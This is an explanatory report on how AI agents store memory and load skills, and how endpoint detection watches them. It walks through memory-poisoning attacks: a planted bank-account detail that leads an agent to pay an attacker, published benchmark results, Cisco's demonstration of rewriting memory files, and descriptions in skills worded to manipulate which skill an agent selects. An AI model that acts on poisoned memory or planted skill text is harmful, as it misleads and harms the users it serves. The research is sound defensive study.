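# Agent memory, third-party skills and the limits of endpoint detection

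## What are agent memory, skills and endpoint detection?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can read files, run commands and use online services as well as write replies. Many agents have a memory, which consists of notes saved for use in later sessions. Many also accept skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of task, often written by strangers. Both are mostly plain text. Companies usually protect the computers on which agents run with endpoint detection and response (EDR). This security software records what programs do, and raises an alert or intervenes when that activity looks like an attack.

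### One request through an agent

The harness is the software around the model. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness, and so are OpenAI's Codex and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the harness provides access to files, runs commands, checks permissions, loads memory and supplies the loop. The model only takes in text and produces more text.

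OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces an example request through Codex, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before the model receives anything, Codex puts the request at the end of a list. The earlier items are base instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. A server turns the list into one long prompt and runs the model on it.

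The model's output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, it is a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so Codex runs it on the user's machine, adds the request and the resulting text to the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. The prompt now includes the contents of the README. The next output may be another tool call, perhaps to edit the file, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message saying that the diagram is in place.

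Codex resends the entire conversation each time it calls the model, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model's only record of the conversation is the text it reads when producing its next output, which is called its context window. The term also refers to the upper limit on that text, which Bolin gives as the maximum number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in one call, including output. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. Harnesses therefore compact long conversations, replacing them with a shorter substitute once they pass some threshold. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file.

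The model receives the user's request, the README, the standing instructions and the output of every command as one sequence of tokens. Instructions and data therefore arrive as the same kind of text, and the later sections all depend on this fact. Codex labels each item with a role, and the roles have an order of priority (system, developer, user, assistant). But the labels are also just input, and although training makes a model likely to give them the intended weight, nothing outside the model enforces it.

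In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score candidates' CVs. One candidate, with no access to that system, hides a line of text in their CV asking for approval, and the model acts on it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them.

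Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from treating the typed text as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from commands, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable for this reason, and recommends limiting what a system can do once an injection succeeds.

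### Where agents keep their memory

Agent memory is text that the harness saves in one session and puts back into the context window in a later one. The model does not change. A new Claude Code session starts without earlier conversations in its context, so anything that should carry over has to be written down.

Instruction files are the simplest kind. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user starts it and in every folder above. It also loads a personal CLAUDE.md from the user's home folder and, if the employer has installed one, a file that covers everyone on the machine. According to Anthropic, the harness joins these files in order from broadest to most specific, and none overrides another. AGENTS.md is the equivalent for coding agents in general, and by default Claude Code reads it in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. A project's instruction file is normally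 in version control with the code, so anyone who copies the repository gets the instructions too.

The harness gives the model the text of CLAUDE.md as a message just after the system prompt, which contains the harness's own opening instructions. Anthropic describes the text as context, not enforced configuration, so the model tries to follow it but may not. For rules that must hold whatever the model does, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are points in the loop where the harness lets outside software inspect or block what happens next.

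Other notes come from the agent. Claude Code has a feature called auto memory, on by default in local sessions, through which the model saves what it judges useful for later. Anthropic lists four kinds of note:

- the user's role and preferences
- corrections the user has made and approaches the user has confirmed
- ongoing work and deadlines
- pointers to outside information, such as an issue tracker

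Each project has a memory folder with an index, MEMORY.md, and a separate file for each memory. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, load at the start of every conversation, and the model opens the other files when it needs them. The user sees a brief message when the agent saves something and can edit or delete any of the files. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files unless the user deletes them.

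OpenClaw relies on such files even more heavily. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a guide to running OpenClaw in a sandbox, describes one Markdown file for the agent's personality and behavioural rules (SOUL.md), one for facts about the user (USER.md), one for long-term memory (MEMORY.md) and a folder of daily notes that the agent distils into long-term memory. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the template for its instruction file, explains the arrangement to the model: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity".

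Some agents accumulate more notes than a context window can hold. Their harnesses often use a vector database, which stores each note with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the note's meaning. The harness also computes an embedding for each request and copies the notes with the closest embeddings into the prompt, so the notes it retrieves depend on how the request is worded. The database may be a file on the user's computer or a remote service.

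Chat services such as ChatGPT keep memories on the provider's servers, attached to the user's account. The provider's software adds them to the prompt there, so they are neither stored on the user's disk nor loaded from it. Where an agent runs also affects which memories it can load. A Claude Code session in the cloud starts from a fresh copy of the repository and does not read the home folder on the user's laptop, so it loads the project's CLAUDE.md but not the laptop's auto memory.

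| Memory store | Who writes it | Where it lies | When it enters the context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, SOUL.md) | Mostly people; the agent can edit them | User's disk, often in a shared repository | At session start |
| The agent's own notes (MEMORY.md, topic files, daily notes) | The agent | Disk of the machine that runs the agent | Index or recent notes at session start, the rest on demand |
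| Session transcripts | The harness | Disk of the machine that runs the agent | When the user resumes the session |
| Vector database | The agent or the harness | User's disk or a remote service | When a note resembles the current request |
| Provider-held memory | The provider's software | Provider's servers | When the provider's software adds it |

How text in these stores can persist and mislead an agent is the subject of the next section.

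### What a skill contains and where it comes from

An instruction file applies to every session, while a skill holds instructions for one kind of job and enters the context window in full only when that job comes up. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short block of settings, two of which are required: a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The body that follows is in Markdown, has no required structure, and can contain whatever helps an agent do the work.

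The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates, images or data files. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, a code-review skill whose body has three steps. The agent is to read all the source files in a folder, run a bundled script named analyze.py on each, and write a security report. Only the second step uses a program that came with the skill. The other two are written instructions that the agent carries out with tools it already has, and a skill can consist entirely of such instructions.

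Skills load in stages to save space. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context window, using about 100 tokens for each. If a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. The agent uses scripts and reference files only when the instructions call for them.

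Anthropic added skills to Claude Code on 16 October 2025. Its *Introducing Claude Skills* describes how users can install a skill from a marketplace or manually copy its folder into ~/.claude/skills. The company made the format an open standard on 18 December, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, support the same combination of an instruction file and bundled scripts.

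A skill marketplace is a public registry from which users install skills. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, works much like a registry for code libraries. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes a listing as a record with an owner, one or more published versions, the files, a change log, download and star counts, and the status of a security scan. Publishing creates a new version that nobody can alter afterwards, and users install a skill with a single command. Other marketplaces collect skills from public code repositories. Liu and Wang's team crawled two of these, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code added skills, and collected 42,447 skills, including duplicates. Neither site required a security review before listing a skill.

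OpenClaw became popular a few weeks later. It had earlier gone by the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. On 4 February 2026 the security company CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026)

 put the project at more than 150,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, a total it had passed within the previous few days. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a dedicated server and keeps its settings and history there. Users often give it wide access to files and the command line, in some cases with full administrator rights. ClawHub was in use by then too: CrowdStrike's removal tool for OpenClaw already looked for a ClawHub settings folder to delete.

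### How endpoint detection works

An endpoint is a computer that people or programs work on, such as a laptop or a server. The first widespread protection for endpoints was antivirus software, which recognises malicious files using methods such as hashes and signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte produces a different one. The antivirus program computes the hash of each file it checks and looks it up in a list of known malware. A signature describes a sequence of bytes that recurs across a family of malicious files, so it can match a variant that nobody has listed yet. Both methods need a file to examine, and an analyst must have already seen something like it.

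EDR products kept these checks and added a record of behaviour. *Mutate to Bypass* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A sensor on each computer collects telemetry, a stream of events about processes (running programs), files and network connections. The sensor blocks some threats immediately, using static analysis and simple local rules. It also sends the telemetry to a central server, which connects events that look harmless individually and can search old records when a new threat is discovered. On Windows, sensors also intercept calls to important system libraries and scan memory, since some malware never writes a file to disk.

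The events come largely from the operating system. Holmwood (2026) names the main source on each platform in *Mind the Gap*, a post on a security company's blog. On Windows, it is Event Tracing for Windows, a built-in logging system that receives events from the kernel (the core of the operating system) and many other components. On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security Framework delivers events to approved security programs and lets them block certain actions before they happen. On Linux, eBPF lets a sensor run small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel to report events.

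Holmwood shows one such event, recorded on Windows while Claude Code carried out a tool call. The event includes the time, the name of the program that started (cmd.exe, the Windows command prompt), its process number, the number of the parent process that started it, and the full command line. An EDR product can use the parent numbers to link events into a tree that shows which program started which. Many detections depend on this information, called process lineage.

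Behavioural rules describe suspicious patterns in the telemetry, as signatures describe suspicious bytes. The textbook case is a document editor that starts a shell. An attacker emails a Word document containing a macro, a small program that runs if the recipient opens the file and allows it to. The macro starts PowerShell, a command shell that comes with Windows, and PowerShell downloads the malware. Hashes help little here, because Word and PowerShell are both genuine Microsoft programs and the document may be new. The process lineage reveals the attack, because ordinary writing in Word doesn't require a command shell. A rule that fires whenever Word starts PowerShell therefore catches many attacks and raises few false alarms.

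EDR adds an agent's activity to the same record. CrowdStrike, which sells EDR, says its customers can examine full process trees of OpenClaw running system tools. However, an agent starts shells as part of its normal work, which a word processor does not.

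## How does poisoned memory steer later sessions?

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into an agent's memory store, and the text takes effect in later sessions. The attacker only has to do this once because the harness then loads the text back into the context window, whereas an ordinary prompt injection has to be inserted each time. An EDR product may record every command that the agent runs, but the reason for a command can be in a note the agent saved weeks before.

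### The four stages

The attack consists of a write, a period of storage, a retrieval (or automatic loading) and an action. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle in a compact notation, which they use for a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that allows comparison between systems. For session t, xₜ is the user's request, and τₜ is the full record of the session: the request, the tool calls, what the tools returned and the final reply. Mₜ is the state of the memory once session t has ended. Two functions connect one session to the next:

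cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The retrieval function ρ runs first. It reads the state left by the previous session, selects what seems relevant to the new request, and returns it as cₜ, which goes into the context window with the request. The write function U runs at the end and stands for whatever a memory system does with the record, such as extracting facts, summarising or merging entries. An instruction file like CLAUDE.md is a simple case in which ρ returns the same text for every request.

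The attacker in this model can only add one piece of text to a tool's output in one session, such as an email the agent opens. They cannot edit the memory, the system prompt or the user's requests. The added text becomes part of τₜ, U may carry it into Mₜ, and ρ may return it in any later session.

In an invented example, the bookkeeper of a joinery firm uses an agent that can read email and make payments, and its memory starts empty. In session 1, the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the day's email. One message appears to come from a supplier, Northgate Timber, and says the company has changed banks. An attacker wrote the message and controls the new account.

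| Session t | Request xₜ | Retrieved from Mₜ₋₁ | New in Mₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise today's email | Nothing | Northgate Timber's account now ends in 4471 (false) |
| 2 | Book a train to Leeds | Nothing relevant | The bookkeeper prefers morning trains |
| 3 | Draft a job advert | Nothing relevant | The firm is hiring a second joiner |
| 4 | Which customers owe us money? | Nothing relevant | Two customers are overdue |
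| 5 | Pay Northgate's March invoice | The entry about the account | Paid Northgate at the account ending in 4471 |

In session 5, ρ reads M₄ and returns the entry about Northgate, and the agent pays the attacker. The email left the context window with the rest of session 1, and the entry doesn't record who sent the email, so it looks like any other fact about a supplier. The request is genuine, the payment service is the usual one, and no new outside content has entered the session, so a filter on incoming content has nothing to catch. The email may still be in the mailbox and the transcript of session 1 on disk, but someone would have to suspect the payment before looking for its cause. M₅ now contains a second entry that seems to confirm the first.

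The attack could also have failed at any stage. The agent might not have saved the detail, the memory system might have dropped it when summarising, ρ might not have returned it, or the model might have asked the bookkeeper to confirm the new account. Most of the research measures how often these failures happen.

### Getting a false entry saved

How hard it is for an attacker to write to an agent's memory depends on what makes the agent save things. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four triggers. An agent may save something because the text it reads contains an instruction to do so, which is the only trigger that requires the attacker to issue anything like a command. It may also follow a standing policy in its system prompt to keep whatever seems relevant. It may condense the conversation into memory when the context window fills up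 or the session ends. Finally, some agents turn a task they have just finished into a reusable procedure, in effect writing their own skills.

Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine structural weaknesses. Two belong to the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two more are in the prompts: policies on what to save are vague, and the prompts for compaction do not ask the model to treat untrusted material differently. The remaining five are in the software around the model:

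- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself.
- Content from every source shares one context window.
- An attacker can influence when compaction happens, because long content fills the window.
- Nothing inspects a procedure that the agent writes for itself.
- Agents that refine their own procedures take each run without an error as confirmation, so a planted step becomes more entrenched with use.

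From these weaknesses they derived six classes of attack, which they tested with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. The targets were OpenClaw and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a second model judged whether the memory now held the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If so, they gave the agent a related request in a new session to see whether it followed the instruction. In the table, the second figure in each pair counts only cases where the memory write succeeded.

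| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved, then followed | Hermes: saved, then followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to save something | 18.3%, 44.2% | 42.7%, 86.3% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.9%, 13.8% | 76.0%, 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction | A claim repeated until it survives summarising | 45.1%, 11.3% | 85.2%, 69.9% |
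| Policy-conformant fact | A false statement that looks worth saving | 8.3%, 5.9% | 64.5%, 42.1% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 31.7%, 11.7% | 73.3%, 35.5% |
| Skill-procedure | An extra step in a task that the agent turns into a procedure | Not applicable | 58.3%, 61.7% |

Multiplying the two figures for each class and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both ran the same model, so the difference comes from the software. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, has a compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. The same features that help an agent with long projects also help the attacker. The absolute rates are less certain because Dash and colleagues tested only one model. For email, Slack and web pages, they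 also supplied the malicious content as a labelled block beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent emails and calendar invitations in 16 attack scenarios to five memory systems, each with four models. On average, the systems stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, largely because most of them save whatever the agent processes. The two that rewrite content before saving it, Mem0 and ExpeL, sometimes lost the attack in the process.

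Models that decide for themselves what to save differ greatly in how often they save false memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document leads an assistant to save a false memory about the user that lies dormant until it becomes relevant. The researchers paired documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with 500 false memories meant to change how the assistant talks and 200 meant to change what it does with its tools. GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the first kind and 91.5% of the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%. Part of the difference is due to the harness. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

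### Why filters for prompt injection miss it

Defences against prompt injection mostly look for commands in content that should contain only data. Dash and colleagues call attacks that leave such traces strong-signal, and they put both kinds of command and the repeated claims in this group. The other three classes are weak-signal. For example, a false statement about a supplier's bank account contains no instruction, and the agent saves it because it looks like a useful fact. A filter cannot recognise this attack from the text alone, because the text does not show whether the statement is true or whether the sender had the right to change the account details.

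Dash and colleagues tried four injection detectors. All four caught fewer weak-signal than strong-signal attacks, and retraining or adapting them for memory poisoning did little to improve overall detection. But their argument applies fully to only half of their taxonomy, because an explicit command to save something is a prompt injection with a delayed effect, and a good injection filter should catch many of them.

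For comparison, Torres and colleagues sent the same agents an ordinary prompt-injection payload from an existing benchmark. The agents stored it about as often as the purpose-made attacks, but in later sessions they acted on it at most 16.7% of the time, because retrieval seldom returned it. An injection that works well within one session can therefore have little effect on later ones, so a detector trained on ordinary injections has learned from examples unlike those that do lasting damage.

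### Whether the entry comes back

A stored memory has no effect until it enters the context window again. Pulipaka and colleagues mixed poisoned memories with harmless ones, then opened new sessions in which a separate model chose which to retrieve. That model retrieved a poisoned memory 90 to 98% of the time for requests related to it, and 3 to 18% of the time for unrelated requests. An attacker who knows roughly what the victim will ask about can therefore expect the memory to be retrieved for those requests and usually not for others.

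Yang and colleagues followed poisoned entries over much longer periods. MemoryDojo contains 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, the longest with 60 sessions. The researchers poisoned one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue its ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems this way, mainly with GPT-5.6-Luna. In the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, four systems stored some form of the poison in about 98 or 99% of runs. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, did so in 61%.

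Retrieval varied far more. A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, returned the poison in 90% of later sessions, while Graphiti, which builds a graph of facts, returned it in only 33%. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the poisoned text word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that did not include it. Someone who checked only the databases would have judged the two systems equally compromised.

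Poison also has less effect in older and fuller memories. Yang and colleagues loaded the systems with about 50 harmless conversations before further tests. Every system retrieved the poison less often than in the same tasks without that history, and the attacker's aim showed up in at most 5.3% of later tasks. The rate fell to zero for Letta, a system that keeps a small core memory permanently in context. Without the extra history, poison had lasted best in Letta, with a success rate of around 15% even more than 30 sessions after the attack. Apparently the attack on Letta depended on getting the poison into core memory, and a crowded history kept it out. Most other experiments start from an empty or lightly filled memory, so they probably overstate the risk to a long-running agent that relies on search.

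Poison can also spread within the memory, as in the last row of the bookkeeper's table. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where retrieval returns the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where it returns a later entry that the agent wrote or changed under the poison's influence. With A-MEM and an unrefined attack, 60% of the poisoned retrievals contained only the original entry, 8% only later entries, and 32% both. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave other poisoned entries in the memory.

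### From retrieval to action

Models do not act on many of the poisoned memories they receive. In the MemoryDojo runs with unrefined attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in roughly a quarter of the sessions where it retrieved a poisoned memory, and in 14% with Mem0. With A-MEM, the agent retrieved poisoned memories in 89.84% of later tasks and acted on them in 23.39% of those, so it acted on them in 21% of all later tasks.

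Yang and colleagues then had another model revise the attack text repeatedly, using results from practice runs on each memory system. The share of later tasks affected rose in all five systems, and for Letta it tripled, from 15% to 46%. Letta's retrieval rate barely changed, but the model was more likely to follow the revised text once it was retrieved. With Mem0, the share of later tasks affected rose from 8% to 21%, but the attack took effect in the session where the agent read it in only 10% of runs, down from 21%, so a test that ended with that session would have shown an improvement in security.

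Pulipaka and colleagues found higher rates of action. When a poisoned memory was in context and related to the request, it influenced conversation in 42% of cases with GPT-5.4 and up to 85% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It influenced actions with tools in 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases. The false memories worked best when they looked like a preference or a requirement of the task, because the model could follow them and still appear to do what the user had asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved the memories aimed at its actions, but it followed most of them when they were already in its memory.

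An attacker can poison an agent's memory with one entry or several. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single entry is openly false, such as one that gives the attacker's server as the company's new address. At the second level, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries that each look harmless, such as one recording that a new server exists, another its speed and a third its address. The agent goes wrong only if it retrieves them together. At the third level, an entry applies only in a particular situation, such as preparing the month-end report, and has no visible effect until then.

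Across ten models without any defence, the answer matched the attacker's target in 62.55% of cases. The rate was 45% at the first level, 52% at the second and 77% at the third. With unpoisoned memory, the models answered correctly 94% of the time, so general incompetence doesn't explain the errors. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from what the agent had retrieved and reran the same requests, about nine in ten of the corrupted answers became correct, which is good evidence that the entries caused the errors. Content that reached memory through tools or other agents did more damage than content in the user's own messages.

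### One email from start to finish

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested the complete attack under conditions that look hard for the attacker, who sends a single email, cannot query the victim's agent and gets no feedback. In each test, the agent used a normal email skill to open one malicious message among ordinary ones in an inbox on a working mail server. The researchers' attack, MemGhost, is a small language model that writes an email designed to plant any false memory it is given. They trained it against an imitation agent that they could fully observe.

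The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, showed no sign of it in its visible reply, and handled a request differently in a new session because of it. MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers built that second agent with the Claude Code software development kit, so the figure does not describe Claude Code as Anthropic ships it.

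Both figures come from background mode, in which a timer wakes the agent to check the mail and the user hears about it only if something needs attention. When the user had asked for an inbox summary, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. On OpenClaw, the agent saved the false memory almost equally often in both modes, but it more often mentioned something that exposed the attack when a user was waiting for an answer. Concise agents are more pleasant to use, but they are also less likely to reveal the attack. MiniMax-M2.5, which tends to write out its reasoning in visible replies, saved the memory in 98% of cases where a user was waiting and kept it hidden in only 21%.

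Five simple hand-written attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the danger with these models depends on attackers who have some skill and a training budget. But MemGhost needed no retuning for other targets. With GPT-5.4 in background mode, its success rate was 80.4% on NanoClaw, 82.1% on Hermes, and 85.7% on OpenClaw when the researchers replaced the memory files with a vector database.

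These results make OpenClaw look far more vulnerable than the 5% implied by MPBench does. Several differences between the experiments help explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues planted 200 false memories directly in OpenClaw and drew their test cases from the 108 that changed its behaviour, which excluded attacks that would have failed at the last stage. Each test also began with a clean workspace, and there was no spam filter to block the email. Finally, they trained MemGhost to favour files that load in every session, such as MEMORY.md. Entries in these files skip the retrieval stage, where many attacks fail, whereas Dash and colleagues describe an OpenClaw that retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool.

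### Why the rates do not line up

The experiments differ in what they count as success and in what they divide by.

| Study | What counts as success | Counted over | Result without defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Saved, hidden from the user, and effective in a new session | 56 pre-selected cases, background mode | 87.5% (GPT-5.4), 71.4% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Saved, retrieved and followed | Later requests related to the false memory | 41.0–73.9% for conversation, 3.0–66.0% for actions |
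| Gao and colleagues | Later answer matches the attacker's target | 1,227 cases, average of ten models | 62.55% |
| Yang and colleagues | Attacker's aim carried out in at least one later session | Same-domain runs, by memory system | 14.5–45.7%, or 30.1–71.0% with revised attacks |
| Dash and colleagues | Saved; then, separately, followed | All cases; then only the saved ones | 34.3% and 17.4% (OpenClaw), 66.7% and 64.7% (Hermes) |

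Only Zhang and colleagues require the attack to stay hidden. Yang and colleagues give the attack many chances, since it only has to affect one session in a long sequence, while the others mostly test a single later conversation or request. Even within one experiment, the main result can vary widely depending on which measure is reported. In the MemoryDojo runs with A-MEM and an unrefined attack, the system stored the poison in 99% of runs and retrieved it in 90% of later sessions. The attack succeeded at least once in 46% of runs, and it succeeded in 21% of later tasks.

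Selection also affects the one test on live products. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand on the public web interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, which saved the false memory in 24, 24 and 22 cases respectively. This confirms that attacks can plant false memories outside a simulation. The selection explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 96% of the memories here but only 6.5% of the action-related ones in the systematic test. The researchers did not test whether the saved memories affected later conversations.

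### Changing the files directly

All of these attacks work only if the agent or its memory system accepts the attacker's content. An attacker can skip that step when memory is stored in files on the user's disk, because any program running under the user's account can edit them. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, demonstrated this on Claude Code.

In Cisco's demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up an unfamiliar repository and agreed when it offered to install the project's packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, a feature attackers have long exploited. Cisco's script overwrote the MEMORY.md file of every project on the machine. It also changed the user's global settings to add a hook that inserted text into the context before each prompt, and edited the shell's configuration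 to turn auto memory back on whenever the user started Claude Code. The compromise carried over to other projects and survived reboots.

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. The researchers then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key, a secret that gives access to an online service. The agent recommended putting the key in a source file shared by the whole team, advised against safer alternatives, and gave no warning. The hook also added text to each prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the memory files alone contributed.

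After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic changed Claude Code. According to Cisco, Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt as of version 2.1.50, so they have less authority over the model. A script can still edit the memory files, and Claude Code still loads the start of MEMORY.md in every conversation. Anthropic told Cisco that it considers the user of the machine fully trusted, that it deliberately extends this trust to scripts running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

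Anthropic has a point, since a malicious installation script can already steal keys or install ordinary malware without touching an agent's memory. But poisoned memory also lets the attacker keep influencing the agent after the package is removed, because the text stays in MEMORY.md. That text contains no code and resembles the project notes around it. An installed skill can alter memory files too.

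### Attempts in the wild

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, on test systems or their own accounts. The main evidence of use outside research comes from Microsoft, which in February 2026 described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some companies added a second request to that prompt, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

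Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, including a security vendor, and none appeared to be criminal. Most of the companies wanted the assistant to treat them as an authority, though some tried to plant whole paragraphs of advertising. Free tools that generate the buttons are marketed to website owners as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

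These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who chooses a supplier on biased advice, are hypothetical. It says the technique's success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft sells security software, and the report includes search queries that customers can run in it to find such links. The review covered only links in email, so it would have missed buttons that people found while browsing.

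The method is also much cruder than those used in the laboratory. The request arrives as the user's own message, so the attack works without the assistant treating data as instructions, and anyone who reads the filled-in prompt can see the request. A poisoned entry in a service such as ChatGPT is then stored on the provider's servers, and the user's computer may have no trace of the attack beyond a link opened in a browser.

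## How does an installed skill gain control of an agent?

A skill can influence an agent more easily than an email can, because the user has installed it on purpose and the harness presents its text to the model as instructions for the job. An email affects later sessions only if the agent saves part of it. But an attacker still needs someone to install the skill and a task for which the agent will choose it.

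### From description to script

Skills load in stages: names and descriptions first, then the body of SKILL.md, then any scripts and linked files. *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) shows how this worked in Claude Code in October 2025. The harness offers the model a tool called Skill, and the tool's definition contains a list of the available skills, which the harness builds from the settings at the top of each SKILL.md. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document:

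1. The model reads the request alongside the list and finds a description that fits.
2. It calls the Skill tool with the name of that skill.
3. The harness returns the location of the skill's folder and the body of SKILL.md, which become part of the conversation.
4. The model follows the new text. It calls for the extraction script in the folder, reads the output and writes the summary.

Claude Code adds the skill to the main conversation as text. It does not start a separate process for the skill or pass the job to a second agent.

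Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions about skills that Codex gives its model. Under these instructions, the model should decide whether a skill applies mainly from its description. It should then read only as much of SKILL.md as it needs, open only the linked files the request calls for, and preferably run or adapt the supplied scripts instead of retyping long code. The model therefore commits to a skill after reading a sentence or two about it, and may run a script it has never read.

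An attacker can exploit each stage differently. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, links the settings block to false claims about identity and permissions, the body to prompt injection, and the scripts to ordinary malicious code.

### How wording influences the choice

The model chooses skills by their descriptions, so a skill's author can influence the choice through wording alone. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) measured this effect in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, using 100 skills from ClawHub, 20 from each of five categories such as email, travel and tax. They made four copies of each skill, which differed from the original only by one sentence added to the description. The added sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, pushed the agent to use it, claimed recent maintenance, or vouched for its safety.

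In each trial, the Hermes agent received a realistic request and had to choose between the original skill and an altered copy. Five requests per skill gave 2,000 trials for each of four models, including GPT-5. On average, the agents chose the altered copy in 77.6% of trials, about three and a half times as often as the original. Both versions did the same job, so an agent with no preference would have chosen each about half the time. All four kinds of sentence worked, and exaggeration and direct urging worked best.

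The two skills differed only in their wording, so the experiment isolates the effect of wording but also gives it more influence than usual. If a user has installed only one email skill, the agent has no such choice to make. The result matters most for agents that search a registry and choose skills themselves.

An attacker can also manipulate the search. ClawHub ranks skills partly by comparing embeddings. Saha and colleagues added about 20 tokens to each SKILL.md, using software to tune them to move the file's embedding closer to that of a query such as "email". With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86% of cases. Ranked against the top 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. An average skill in so small a field would reach the top ten about half the time and the top three about 15% of the time,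 so the gain was larger for the top three.

Additions tuned on a different embedding model did much worse, reaching the top three in 14 to 24% of cases. An attacker therefore gains most by testing against the model the registry uses.

Popularity also counts. For a more realistic test, Saha and colleagues used a formula modelled on ClawHub's ranking, in which s is a skill and q a query:

S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads)

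The first term measures matching words, and the second measures the similarity of the embeddings. If the logarithm is natural, the first 579 downloads (the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills) add about 0.51 to the score, and the next 579 add only about 0.06. Altered skills with the average number of downloads outranked the baseline in 74% of cases. Altered skills with no downloads outranked newly published skills in 94% of comparisons at launch, but in only 40% an hour later.

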